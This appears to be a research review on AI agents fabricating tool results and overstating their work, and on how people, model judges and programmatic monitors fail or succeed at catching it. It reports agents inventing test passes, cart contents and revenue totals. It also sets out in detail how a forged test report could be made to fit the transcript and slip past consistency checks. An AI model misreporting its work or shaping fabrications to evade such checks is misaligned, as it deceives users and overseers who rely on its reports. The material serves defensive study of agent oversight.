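Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Review to Reuse*, tested 20 people who used AI agents at least once a week. Participants watched a replay of an agent doing an office task, such as screening CVs or sorting news articles, and judged whether it had succeeded. Every replay contained an error. Participants gave the right verdict in 7 of 23 sessions with an ordinary chat interface, and in 15 of 23 when the interface also showed a diagram of the agent's steps.

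In 13 of the chat sessions, participants looked only at the final output or did no visible checking, and they were right in one. In the other ten, they compared sources, such as the request and the output, and were right in six. One participant saw three CVs go in and three rows come out and assumed the task had worked, "like when you get your bank statement, you assume the summary is correct".

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete short Python tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code had a flaw but passed the checks supplied with the task. Participants fixed the flaw in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the final code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

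In 65 of the 71 tasks, these participants went beyond the required check, such as by running an example or asking the agent to look over its code. But a check aimed at the task's requirements produced evidence of the flaw in only 35 tasks, and in five of those the participants didn't recognise it. So Premise 3 is a little too simple, because people often do check, but not in a way that would find the fault.

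These rates don't transfer directly to forged results. The checks in this study had passed, so running them again would have changed nothing. If an agent invents a passing test run for code that fails, anyone who reruns the tests will find out.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three 12-person studies with Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. In the third study, participants had about five minutes to judge each answer, and half of the answers were wrong. The reported percentages and averages imply that participants rejected 26 of 48 wrong answers and 2 of 48 correct ones. In the second study, participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical", which is close to Premise 3.

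The first of the three studies included two cases closer to fabrication. One participant was ordering a pizza and added two side dishes. The agent logged that three items were in the cart, and the participant read this and believed it, but there were only two. In another task, which involved comparing aquarium ticket prices, the agent couldn't find the youth price in six runs and estimated it. Only three of the six participants noticed. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues don't say how openly the agent labelled the estimate, so it may not count as a fabricated observation. In the pizza order, a person clearly accepted a false report of an action, but this is only one case.

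Premise 3 therefore has reasonable support from small studies, mostly of ordinary mistakes. But even if all three premises are true, the argument must also assume that an agent's fabrication is about as convincing to its reader as an emulator's output is to a judge. The fabrication could be more or less convincing than that.

### Why fabrications may be less convincing than emulated output

Researchers give emulators help such as documentation, recorded responses and instructions to be realistic. Souly and colleagues found that when the model simulating the tools in an audit had too little guidance, it could produce responses that "seem obviously fake". An agent that invents a result in the middle of a task may be closer to that model.

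An agent may also invent an observation incidentally. *Why do models task game*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes DeepSeek v4 Pro using rough calculations in its reasoning to persuade itself that it may have succeeded at a task, and notes that misrepresented work often involves no planned deception. Because a model in that position isn't trying to imitate a tool, it may report a rounder number than a tool would return, or leave out the units and timings that normally come with it. If the user can see the reasoning, they can also see the rough calculation.

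An agent's fabrication is also often just a claim in its prose, with no tool result to support it. If an agent writes that it ran the tests but never did, a reader can look back through the transcript and find no test run, however plausible the claim is. The emulator studies have no equivalent check. An emulator's output appears after a matching call, where a tool result belongs, and the judges in the realism studies only had to decide whether the text looked right.

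Agents may also be more likely to fabricate a result when a tool is broken or a task is going badly, whereas emulator studies score responses to ordinary calls, most of which should succeed. An agent's fabricated success may therefore come right after several errors in the transcript, and a reader who has seen four database connections fail may wonder why the fifth worked.

### Why fabrications may be more convincing than emulated output

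A user normally sees only the forged response, while the judges in the paired comparisons also had a real one to compare it with. Souly and colleagues tried a method closer to ordinary reading, in which a model looked back on a single session and said whether it had been an evaluation. On ordinary coding tasks, models labelled real sessions as evaluations about as often as simulated ones. The same models also did badly on pairs, so this result doesn't show how much harder the task is without a comparison.

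Most users don't expect a forgery either. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results after three tasks, and the share of hidden flaws they fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. One participant, who had felt sure of all three tasks but failed one, suspected a trap and checked more thoroughly afterwards. Practice may explain part of the increase, but a user who has never caught an agent making a false report is more like a participant in the first round, and even those participants knew they were in a study.

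Users may also read very little of what an agent produces:

- Wu and colleagues cite *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), an interview study, as finding that developers did little monitoring while a coding agent worked and mostly reviewed the results afterwards.
- *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) describes how much that review varies. Some users look at each changed file, others click "Accept All", and some simply send the next request, which accepts the changes automatically.
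- *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites a developer whose weekly output grew from a few hundred lines of code to between 10,000 and 20,000 after adopting coding agents. To read all of it in a 40-hour week, the developer would have to get through 250 to 500 lines an hour and do nothing else.

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) argue in *SpecBench* that when agents write more code than people can review, oversight depends on automated tests alone. An agent that can pass off one invented test result as real then gets past the only remaining check.

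The agent also has much less to invent than an emulator. An emulator in an audit may have to invent an entire codebase, whereas an agent that has already run the tests once has the real output in its context. If the last run ended with 41 passes and 1 failure, the agent only has to write "42 passed" and a believable time. Transluce gives an example of an honest report from a real session, with the test result "256 passed, 8 deselected in 5.52s". An agent that had seen an earlier run of the same suite could have written that line without running anything.

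A short invention also blends in with genuine material, as Lim and Neo found for nearly every combination of scenario and target model. In all but one combination, the difference in realism between continuations and their real sources was within two standard errors of zero. In the exception, the continuation scored 5.5 points lower. With only ten sessions per combination, they could have missed modest differences, and the judge was a model rather than a person.

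An invented success is usually what the reader expects. Tests normally pass after an agent fixes a bug, so a report that they passed gives the reader no reason to check it. A reader would probably look more closely at an unexpected failure.

Emulator studies can err in either direction, depending on what the agent invents. They probably understate how convincing a one-line success message is when it follows a genuine run of the same tool, but they may well overstate how convincing a long invented log is when the tool never responded.

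### The chance that an unflagged session contains a fabrication

Even a reader who is somewhat better than chance at spotting fabrications may learn little from finding nothing wrong. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect. Let r be the share of sessions that contain a fabrication, d the share of those that the reader flags, and f the share of honest sessions that the reader flags by mistake. The chance that an unflagged session contains a fabrication is

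r(1 − d) / (r(1 − d) + (1 − r)(1 − f))

The following numbers are purely illustrative. Suppose r = 2%, d = 10% and f = 4%. The 2% is about the rate at which Transluce found severe overselling in *SWE-chat*, though not all of those cases were fabrications. Out of 10,000 sessions:

- 200 contain a fabrication, and the reader flags 20 of them and passes 180.
- 9,800 are honest, and the reader flags 392 of them and passes 9,408.

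The reader passes 9,588 sessions, and 180 of them (1.9%) contain a fabrication. The rate before the review was 2%, so the review made almost no difference. A flag isn't very informative either, since only 20 of the 412 flagged sessions (4.9%) contain a fabrication.

Even a low chance of fabrication per session can add up over many sessions. If a developer passes 50 such sessions in a month and they are independent, the chance that at least one contains a fabrication is 61%.

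The next table keeps the 2% and the 4% and changes only the share of fabrications the reader flags.

| Fabrications flagged | Chance of a fabrication in an unflagged session | Chance of a fabrication in a flagged session |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.9% | 4.9% |
| 54% | 1.0% | 22% |
| 90% | 0.2% | 31% |

The 54% is the share of wrong answers that participants caught in the last study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, where the false alarm rate was also about 4%. Those participants spent almost four minutes on each answer and had only to judge it. If people who try that hard catch fabrications at the same rate, a review would halve the risk. Reviews by people who only skim the closing message are probably nearer the first row.

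The result depends much more on the reader's skill than on the exact starting rate. If 10% of sessions contained a fabrication, the reader in the first row would lower that figure only to 9.4%.

### Several forged results in one session

An agent that forges more observations gives its reader more chances to notice. If the reader catches each forged observation with probability 10%, independently of the others, all k pass with probability 0.9ᵏ, which is 59% for 5, 35% for 10 and 12% for 20. Under these assumptions, the reader is more likely than not to catch at least one if the agent forges seven or more.

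But the catches aren't really independent, and the error can go either way.

Differences between readers make it more likely that every forgery passes. Dissanayake and colleagues found that beginners fixed 17% of the hidden flaws and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. If half of all readers never look at tool results and the other half catch 20% of forgeries, the average catch rate is still 10%. But 20 forged observations all pass 51% of the time, compared with 12% if every reader caught 10%, because half the readers would miss any number of them. Any variation between readers has this effect if the average stays the same and there is more than one forgery.

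Forgeries can also share a weakness. In Transluce's case of the sixteen empty answers, the user knew that the agent had never asked a question, which was enough to expose all sixteen inventions. If each had instead had an independent 10% chance of being caught, there would have been a 19% chance that all sixteen passed.

Contradictions work in the opposite direction. Each forged result has to agree with the others, and the number of pairs that could clash grows from 10 among 5 results to 190 among 20. The last column of the table shows the effect if each pair adds a 1% chance that the reader notices a contradiction.

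| Forged observations | All pass, independent catches | All pass, half the readers never look | All pass, each pair may also clash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 66% | 53% |
| 10 | 35% | 55% | 22% |
| 20 | 12% | 51% | 2% |

Whether a reader catches a forgery may also depend on what they have just seen. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, some of the agent's code openly failed the supplied checks. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden flaws when the flawed task came straight after such a failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Readers of a transcript might therefore be more likely to catch a forgery just after a genuine error, and less likely after a run of smooth results. The 1 of 11 figure comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.

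A reader who catches one forgery will probably recheck the whole session. That affects how many forgeries the reader finds, but not the probabilities in the table, because the agent had already failed to pass off all of them when the first was caught.

### A direct test

An experiment with only genuine and fabricated reports would leave out the emulators. To test the inference itself, researchers could give people real, emulated and agent-fabricated versions of the same observation. The fabricated version is the hardest to obtain. If the researchers simply ask an agent to forge a result, they turn it into an emulator. They could instead proceed as follows:

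1. They run agents on ordinary tasks with real tools, some of which fail or return nothing. The agents get no instruction to invent anything.
2. They compare each agent's claims with the harness's own record and keep the sessions in which the agent made up a result.
3. They restore the files and accounts to their state at that moment, repair the tool if necessary, and run the call. This gives the real version.
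4. They give an emulator the tool's documentation, some recorded responses and the session so far, and have it write its own version.
5. They give each reviewer one version of each session, without revealing where the observation came from.

The three versions need the same format, or reviewers could tell them apart by their position in the transcript. One group of reviewers could see each version as a tool result. Another could see only a closing message based on that version, written in the agent's usual style, to cover the common case in which the fabrication is a sentence in the agent's report.

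The reviewers should work as they normally would. Their task could be to decide, with reasons, whether to accept the agent's work, ask for changes or investigate further, rather than to hunt for forgeries. They should also have a realistic number of sessions to review and no minimum reading time. A second group with more time would show how much of the failure comes from haste.

Fabrications should be uncommon in the experiment, since reviewers who see one in half their sessions will start looking for them. But a realistic rate makes the experiment very large. To distinguish a 90% acceptance rate from an 80% one by the usual statistical standards, the researchers need about 200 judgments of each version, and more if each reviewer judges several sessions. Getting 200 judgments of fabrications would require 10,000 reviews if 2% of sessions contained one, or 2,000 if 10% did. The researchers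 could use Bayes' rule to convert results obtained at 10% to a lower rate, though reviewers might be less alert when fabrications are rarer.

The real versions show how often reviewers wrongly reject genuine output. The study by Wu and colleagues could not measure this, because every replay contained an error and a reviewer who rejected everything would have had a perfect score.

If reviewers accepted the fabricated and emulated versions equally often, emulators would be a good stand-in for fabricating agents. If they rejected more of the fabricated ones, the emulator studies would overstate how convincing an agent's fabrications are. If they accepted both as often as the real output, casual review would not protect against either.

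*DiscoveryAgent* (2026) offers a useful model for part of this design. In that study, machine-learning researchers had an hour to review a paper written by an agent, into which the experimenters had put 36 errors. All the reviewers got the same paper and code. One group could search the code but not use AI, and the other had an AI agent to help with the audit. The reviewers described problems in their own words, and the experimenters used a rubric to match these descriptions to the planted errors. The same method would work for reviewers' reasons for doubting an observation. But an hour is far longer than a casual review, and the errors came from the experimenters rather than from the agent that wrote the paper.

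*Beyond fabrication* (2026), which examines numbers in papers written by AI research agents, reports a related gap. Most evidence that agents' reports are unreliable comes from expert reviewers or a single model acting as judge, and according to the paper, no earlier study is known to have checked such verdicts claim by claim against blinded human labels. A direct test would need labels of that quality for its fabricated versions. The harness's record can show that a tool never ran, but someone still has to decide whether the agent's sentence claimed it did.

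## Finding fabrications from the transcript alone

The harness records every tool call it runs and every result, so an invented result often contradicts something in the transcript. A person or a language model can look for the contradiction by reading the transcript, or a program can compare each value the agent claims with the recorded calls and results. Language models that read transcripts have so far missed many faults and raised many false alarms. Programs do better, but they only find fabrications that disagree with the record.

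### Reading for the faulty step

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHallu*, tested whether language models can find the step where an agent went wrong. They collected 693 transcripts from seven agent frameworks, with an average of 7.6 steps each. In 443 of them the agent gave a plausible but wrong answer, and in the other 250 it was right. Human annotators marked the responsible step in each wrong transcript, meaning the earliest step whose correction would have led to the right answer. They sorted the errors into five categories:

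- **Planning:** the agent starts from a false premise or sets itself the wrong subtask.
- **Retrieval:** it searches for the wrong thing, finds incorrect material or misrepresents what it found.
- **Reasoning:** it draws a wrong conclusion or miscalculates.
- **Human interaction:** it passes on incorrect information from the user.
- **Tool use:** it omits a necessary call, passes wrong arguments, makes a needless call or makes parallel calls that conflict.

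The tool-use category therefore covers bad tool calls but not invented results. It would include an agent that skips a call and answers anyway, while misreporting what a search returned would count as a retrieval error.

| Model | Right about whether the answer was wrong | Found the step, all errors | Found the step, tool-use errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.6% | 32.7% | 4.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.8% | 41.1% | 14.6% |
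| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66.1% | 33.4% | 19.4% |
| Average of five proprietary models | 67.7% | 35.7% | 11.6% |
| Random guessing | 49.5% | 8.7% | 7.2% |

The first column is less impressive than it looks, because a model that labeled every transcript as wrong would score 63.9%. On tool-use errors, GPT-5 did no better than chance at identifying the faulty step. But the annotators, who had the correct answers and model-written solutions to work from, initially agreed on the faulty step more often for tool-use tasks (85.4%) than in any other domain. So the faulty step was usually identifiable, at least to someone who knew what the outcome should have been.

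These rates probably understate how well models would do on an ordinary mix of transcripts. Liu and colleagues had four models judge every transcript and dropped those on which all four agreed, to remove trivial cases, so hard cases are overrepresented in the benchmark. The models in the table also date from 2025.

GPT-5 found the faulty step less often in longer transcripts, succeeding in 40.3% of cases with up to five steps and 23.9% of those with eleven or more. Many coding sessions run far longer than that. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), a study of AI research agents, describes one likely reason. A model given a single open-ended request to criticise a long transcript reliably focuses on whatever stands out in the last few thousand tokens. Liu and colleagues raised GPT-5's success rate from 32.7% to 42.7% by showing it the transcript one step at a time, but this used more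 than three times as many tokens.

### Planted faults and an industrial audit

In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on faults they had planted, as part of a benchmark called HaluCheck. For the agent part, they took real transcripts and had a language model alter one turn, then rewrite the later turns to keep the session coherent. In one example, a database returns an author's name with the ID 5, and the altered agent reports an ID of 8. This is a small fabricated observation, because no tool returned an 8.

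Of 14 models, GPT-5.4 was the most accurate on the English transcripts (72.4%) and Gemini 3.1 Pro on the Chinese ones (64.6%). Guessing would give about 50%. On average, the models flagged 84% of the transcripts in which the agent misreported a tool's result. Their overall accuracy was much lower, so they must also have flagged many sound transcripts.

Some of the errors may come from flaws in the benchmark. When Qiu and colleagues checked a sample by hand, about 92% of the English alterations and 84% of the Chinese ones were valid. The team also ran the same 14 models on the AgentHallu transcripts, where the faults are natural rather than planted. A model's accuracy on one set was only weakly correlated with its accuracy on the other (0.17), but the share of faulty transcripts it flagged was strongly correlated (0.87). A model that flags more planted faults therefore tends to flag more natural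 ones, but it isn't necessarily good at telling faulty transcripts from sound ones.

Badave, Borse and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Answers*, compared a model judge with human reviewers on 225 transcripts from simulated industrial work, such as monitoring the chillers that cool a building. The reviewers found hallucinations in 68.3% of the transcripts, spending 8 to 12 minutes on each. The judge and the reviewers agreed in 78.6% of cases on whether a transcript contained a hallucination.

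The judge caught some types of error much more often than others. It found 78 of 95 procedural errors, in which an agent skipped a required step or claimed to have completed one that was absent from the record. But it found only 3 of 17 references to things that were not in the record, such as an earlier result that no tool had returned. With so few cases, the 95% interval for the second rate is wide, from about 6% to 41%.

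The judge may not have been given the tools' output, which a judge needs in order to check whether an agent is citing a real result. The prompt that Badave and colleagues published has places for the question, the expected answer, the agent's thinking and its final response, but no separate place for what the tools returned.

In one of their transcripts, a user asks whether the water flow in Chiller 6 was abnormal during a week in April 2020. One agent downloads the sensor history, and another calls an anomaly-detection tool, which returns an empty result. A third agent then tells the user that anomalies were detected. Someone who reads only that answer has no reason to doubt it, but a program could catch the problem simply by checking whether the detection tool returned anything.

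### Fabrication after a tool fails

In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) deliberately broke tools to test whether agents would admit that something had gone wrong. Their test environment had real files, real databases, a restricted command line and a local web server with prepared responses. They wrote 30 tasks with known answers, each with a second way to reach the answer if the first tool failed.

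In each run, one of nine faults affected the first call that matched a chosen target. Three faults were temporary, so repeating the call worked half the time. The other six were permanent, so the agent had to find another route or report that the data was unavailable. Four agents completed 2,100 runs. Claude Opus 5.5 then compared each final answer with the correct one and classified it as correct, fabricated (wrong or unsupported values stated as fact), or an honest failure.

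This definition of fabrication is broad. It covers both an agent that makes up a figure after a tool refuses access and one that correctly adds up incomplete data but presents the sum as the full total. Only the first agent has invented a tool result, while the second has done something closer to overstating partial work.

| Fault | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial result, with no error message | 38.3% | 22.2% | 39.5% |
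| Malformed output | 16.4% | 28.1% | 55.6% |
| Permission denied | 15.3% | 78.1% | 6.6% |
| Timeout | 14.7% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
| Network error | 13.9% | 27.8% | 58.3% |
| Login required | 13.2% | 53.4% | 33.3% |
| Program ends with an error code | 11.1% | 33.3% | 55.6% |
| File or page not found | 11.1% | 30.3% | 58.6% |
| Database locked | 6.1% | 38.6% | 55.3% |

Partial results led to by far the most fabrication. In one run, a tool returned half the rows of a revenue table, and the agent reported total revenue of $32,000 when the true figure was $48,750. The 38.3% fabrication rate probably understates the problem, because in 101 of the 324 partial-result runs the fault never occurred or changed nothing.

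Across all faults, DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in 5.5% of its runs, Llama-3.1-70B in 18.7%, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 19.0% and Llama-3.1-8B in 25.9%. Haiku found the correct answer almost as often as DeepSeek but fabricated more than three times as often, so an agent that usually succeeds may still fabricate when it fails. Even DeepSeek fabricated in 27.2% of its partial-result runs.

To check that the content of the response caused the fabrications, Kaynar and colleagues gave three different responses to the same call. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs when they received misleading partial data, 19.8% when they received a valid but empty result, and 16.0% when the tool said the data was unavailable. The last two figures are more relevant to invented tool output because those responses gave the agent nothing to misread.

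#### Few retries

Agents that fabricated had rarely retried the failed call. With permanent faults, agents that retried a visibly failing call at most once fabricated in 20.7% of runs, compared with 11.9% after two retries and 7.0% after three or more. Kaynar and colleagues conclude that fabrication more often comes from what they call silent ingestion, in which the agent accepts faulty data on first contact and builds an answer on it, than from an agent trying repeatedly and giving up.

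The retry figures are weaker evidence than they look, because runs with partial results, which don't visibly fail, tend to fall in the row with the fewest retries and also have the highest fabrication rate. When the tool refused access outright, the fabrication rate stayed between 11% and 15% however often the agent retried. Better evidence for silent ingestion is that agents repeated the call at most once in 554 of the 609 runs where data came back partial or malformed. The other 55 runs are too few to show whether repeating the call would have helped.

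An instruction never to fabricate had a similar limitation. It lowered the overall fabrication rate from 17.3% to 13.7%, mostly in cases where the tool had returned an explicit error. It didn't help with partial results, because an agent that hasn't detected the missing rows has no reason to apply the instruction.

### A monitor that looks values up

Kaynar and colleagues also built a Monitor to catch fabricated answers before they reach the user. In an early version, a language model judged whether the final answer was fabricated. Of its 118 rejections, 39 were of correct answers and 46 of wrong ones. The model had no reliable way to identify correct answers, so it separated them from wrong ones barely better than chance.

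The final version leaves most of the decision to ordinary code:

1. If the task asks for a sum, an average or a count, the code recalculates it from the rows that the agent retrieved, and rejects the answer if the two disagree.
2. For other answers, the code picks out the main values and rejects the answer if none of them appears in any tool output.
3. If the answer contains no value to look up, the Monitor asks the agent to restate its result and checks again.
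4. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reads whatever remains, but only to decide whether the agent has answered a different question from the one the user asked.

After a rejection, the agent can revise its answer once, so a correct answer rejected by mistake isn't necessarily lost. Sonnet 4.6 also reviews each step during the run once an error has appeared, and can prompt the agent to stop repeating a hopeless call or to look elsewhere.

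| | No Monitor | Code checks only | Full Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 45.6% | 54.7% | 56.3% |
| Fabricated, all faults | 17.3% | 13.4% | 10.8% |
| Fabricated, partial results | 38.3% | 40.7% | 32.1% |

The code checks also rejected some correct answers because they misread tasks in which the answer was a converted total. With the full Monitor, Haiku's rate of correct answers fell by 5.7 points and its fabrication rate fell by 6.9. For the other three agents, however, correct answers rose as fabrication fell. The early version's record of rejections gives little reason to expect that result from a single model judgment.

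The Monitor did poorly on the cases in the last row. In the revenue example, the agent received half the rows and added them up correctly. When the code recalculates the total from the rows in the transcript, it also gets 32,000, so the answer passes. The answer also addresses the right question, so there is nothing for Sonnet 4.6 to flag. Supervision during the run doesn't help either, because it starts only after an error, and a shortened table doesn't contain one. In 224 of the 324 partial-result runs, the Monitor never acted.

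The published rates imply that partial results accounted for about a third of the fabricated answers without the Monitor and nearly half with it. The Monitor had removed many of the answers that contradicted the record, and a larger share of the remaining answers agreed with the record.

### Three consistency checks on a forged test run

A consistency check tests whether the parts of one transcript agree with each other. The Monitor uses a few such checks, and other projects use stricter ones. The coding agent with the date bug can show what each of them catches. Suppose its harness recorded these calls:

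| Time | Tool call | Observation |
|---|---|---|
| 14:02:10 | `pytest` | 42 tests collected, 41 passed, 1 failed in 3.12s |
| 14:03:05 | Edit `dates.py` to fix the bug | Saved |
| 14:03:30 | Edit `test_dates.py` to add one test | Saved |
| 14:03:52 | `pytest test_dates.py` | 7 tests collected, 7 passed in 0.41s |

At 14:03:54 the agent writes, "As a last step I ran the full suite, and all 42 tests passed in 3.08s." In fact, after the fix it ran only the seven tests in one file. The three checks below are ordered from least to most demanding.

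#### Does a matching call exist?

The weakest check is to look for a call that could have produced the claimed result. OverclaimBench does this by comparing the files an agent said it had read with those it had opened. A missing call is strong evidence of fabrication if the record is complete, but finding a call proves little.

*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) has an example of each. In a flight-booking task, an agent clicked on a page and waited, but never requested the snapshot that would have shown it the result. It then announced "Perfect!" and described a page it hadn't seen. In another task, an agent sent a new employee a welcome email that said the staff handbook was attached, but the arguments of the email call contained no attachment. A model judge caught this by comparing the claim with the call, so a model can judge well when it has a specific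 claim and the relevant call to check it against.

The forged test run passes this check if the program looks only for a `pytest` call after the last edit, because there is one at 14:03:52. If the program also compares the arguments, it will find that the call covered a single file, and the report will fail the check. Comparing arguments wouldn't help if the agent had called `make check`, because that command doesn't show how many tests it runs.

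#### Does the reported value appear in an observation?

*AgentLTL* (2026), a framework for checking agents' transcripts against formal rules, can apply a stricter check by requiring every entity in the final answer to appear in an earlier tool output. This would catch the author ID of 8 unless another tool had returned an 8.

The forged report's 42 appears in the first observation, but its 3.08 appears nowhere. The Monitor rejects an answer only if none of its main values can be found, so the 42 would be enough for the report to pass. A rule requiring every value to appear would reject the report, but it would also reject an honest agent's answer if the agent had rounded a number, converted a currency or added up a column, unless the program could repeat the calculation.

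A fabrication can easily satisfy even the strict rule. If the agent had copied the time from the first run and written "all 42 tests passed in 3.12s", both numbers would appear in the record, but they would come from a run in which a test failed.

Some claims contain no value to look up. For example, a coding agent reported "All clean" based on a code checker's summary line. Yang and colleagues suggest displaying such a line next to the claim, which would let a reader notice that it shows only that the run finished, not that the code was clean. They also propose checking individual claims before the agent delivers its report, so that it can correct any errors.

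#### Do the details agree across steps?

The most demanding check combines information from several steps. The agent added a test at 14:03:30, so a full run after that should have collected 43 tests, but the agent reported 42. The reported duration of 3.08 seconds is also too long, because the agent says the full run was its last step, and only two seconds passed between the start of the previous call and the message. Copying the first run's duration of 3.12 seconds wouldn't have hidden the fabrication, because the count would still be wrong and the time still too long.

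Programs can do this for more complicated records too. *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (2026) describes state replay, in which a program goes through a shopping agent's successful tool results in order and rebuilds the customer's cart after each change. If the agent says the cart contains three items and the replay produces two, the claim is false, even if all three product names appear somewhere in the transcript. The paper uses a model judge only for questions the record can't settle, such as what a message would mean to the customer.

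A recount can be enough. In one case from Yang and colleagues, an agent miscounted its pending tasks. Recounting the list gave the right number, but someone still had to put the corrected total into the finished document.

Comparing steps can also expose some partial results. If the agent had counted the rows in the revenue table before reading it, and the read then returned half as many, the two observations would be inconsistent. The Monitor's recalculation doesn't check for this because it uses only the rows the agent received. If the agent never counted the rows, the transcript has no earlier count to compare with the read.

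### Fabrications that fit the record

A careful fabrication can pass all three checks. Suppose the agent's last call had been `make check`, the harness had saved only the final word of its output ("done"), and the agent had then written "all 43 tests passed". A plausible call exists, and the count is right. The number 43 doesn't appear in any observation, but it is the sum of the original 42 tests and the one new test, so a checker that allows simple arithmetic would accept it.

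It is unknown how often agents invent results that fit the earlier transcript. In the Qwen team's tests, emulators scored better for consistency than for factual accuracy, which suggests that staying consistent with earlier steps is the easier part of inventing a result. But the emulators still failed many of the checks that required an exact value from an earlier turn. An agent has one advantage over an emulator because it can choose a claim with few details to get wrong.

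A genuine tool call can also return text the agent made up, as when an agent runs a script that only prints a fake test result such as "43 passed in 3.20s". To catch this, a checker would have to trace where each value first appears and flag those the agent wrote before any tool returned them. This rule needs exceptions too, since agents often have good reasons to write a value first, such as a date they pass to a search tool.

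The flight-booking agent shows how an unsupported claim can come to look supported without any attempt to deceive. After describing the page it hadn't seen, the agent created two real calendar events with flight times, a reservation number and the status "confirmed". Its later message that the flights were in the calendar was true, and the transcript contained the matching tool calls. Someone who checked only that message, or only the calendar, would find no discrepancy.

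The partial revenue total is harder to catch than any of these. The agent has invented nothing, its arithmetic is right, and every later step builds on the same incomplete table, so the transcript is consistent. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* reports a similar limit for research agents. Errors of unit or scale, and results computed on toy data instead of real data, are often found only when someone rederives a number from the agent's code. The paper's judge therefore gets a working environment as well as the transcript.

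### Gaps in the record

All three checks assume that the transcript contains everything the agent did, but in long sessions it often doesn't. The harness may have replaced earlier steps with a summary, or the agent may have passed part of the job to a subagent whose calls are in a separate log. *Transect* (2026), a tool for studying long transcripts, keeps separate tables for subagents and for steps replaced by summaries. It has to infer some of these replacements because the transcript doesn't record them, so an auditor may not know that steps are missing.

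Gaps in the transcript weaken the first check most. Suppose a subagent did run the full suite at 14:03:40, all 43 tests passed, and the auditor has only the main agent's transcript. An honest report of that run would have no matching call or observation. A checker that treats every missing call as a fabrication would wrongly flag the report. If it excused every missing call instead, any agent could pass by claiming to have delegated the work.

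*AgentEval* (2026), a method for assessing agents that change files and records, handles this with a third verdict. For a set of requirements, its assessment Y is

- **+** if the evidence establishes that every requirement is met
- **−** if the evidence establishes a violation
- **?** if the available facts establish neither

The test run gets a minus if the record is complete and shows no full run after the last edit. It gets a question mark if a section of the record is missing, because the run could have happened there. Some claims can be shown to be wrong even with a section missing. For example, if the agent's own observations show that the suite has 43 tests, a claim that it has 42 is wrong.

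Marking a claim as unresolved is more useful than guessing, but it leaves the user without an answer. In a long session with several subagents, many claims could remain unresolved, including important ones. Rereading the transcript more carefully won't settle them. To check the test run, someone would need the missing log or would have to rerun the suite on the files the agent left behind.

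## Checks on state and side effects outside the transcript

Rerunning the test suite would show whether the reported results are correct, because the agent's report can't affect how the tests turn out. A language model can imitate the text an action would have returned, but that text can't by itself make the change the action would have made. For example, if an agent invents the confirmation for an email or a file edit, the recipient still has no email and the file is unchanged.

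A reviewer who looks for the change therefore doesn't have to judge how realistic the report is. There are four main ways to look:

1. Run the call again and compare the two results.
2. Compare the files, database or account with the state they should now be in. This is a state check.
3. Look for a trace that the action must leave with a third party, such as a payment company or the recipient of a message. This is a side-effect check.
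4. Consult a record that the harness or the tool wrote, kept where the agent can't alter it.

### Running the call again

Re-running works best when the same call always returns the same result. Most of the simulated weather, medical records, shopping and calendar tools in Gurram (2026), *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, behaved this way. Gurram replayed 10,396 successful calls from stored transcripts and got the recorded observation every time, except for forecast dates that depended on the day of the run.

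A program then worked out from each user's question which calls the agent should have made, recomputed their results and compared them with the agent's answer. An agent failed if it skipped a necessary call or reported a temperature the tool would not have returned.

Three people had also labelled some of the answers as right or wrong. They had only a description of each task, such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai", without the correct values. The program could check 85 of these answers, and it disagreed with the majority of annotators on 18. The recomputed results supported the program in 16 of those cases and were unclear in the other two. In eight of the 18, the agent had described a plausible result without running any tool, and most annotators had marked it as correct. These eight cases show that people can accept a fabricated observation, but they don't give an acceptance rate, because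 they come only from the disagreements and the annotators may have rejected other fabrications.

A flaw in Gurram's harness made such answers common. It had no stop sequence like LangChain's, and when a model wrote an action and a final answer together, the harness accepted the answer without running the action. The share of transcripts with a fabricated result ranged from 0% to 42.5% across 13 older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

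A re-run takes about as long as the original call, which may be a few seconds for a small test suite and days for a large simulation. Web pages are quick to check. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, Basu (2026) had a program fetch the pages that agents cited as sources, which added 200 to 500 milliseconds and caught 78.4% of the invented citations. A fetch can fail or mislead when a site limits requests, blocks certain countries or has changed the page.

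A matching result shows that the claim is accurate, but not that the agent ran anything. A different result can be just as ambiguous. Several sessions wrote to Gurram's simulated calendar at the same time, so a repeated call could return a different result, and the program had to rely on the observation the agent had received.

People sometimes use "replay" for a weaker check than running the steps again. *Actions with Receipts* (2026), which describes a system for auditing agents, separates the two. One pass reloads the stored records and verifies that they are still consistent with each other. The other runs the steps again and compares the results. Reloading the records can show that nobody has tampered with them, but only rerunning the steps tests the call itself.

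### Spot checks

A reviewer who can't re-run everything can re-run a random sample. If each result has probability p of being in the sample, and the agent fabricated k of them, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

| Fabricated results | Re-run 10% | Re-run 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 30% |
| 5 | 41% | 83% |
| 10 | 65% | 97% |

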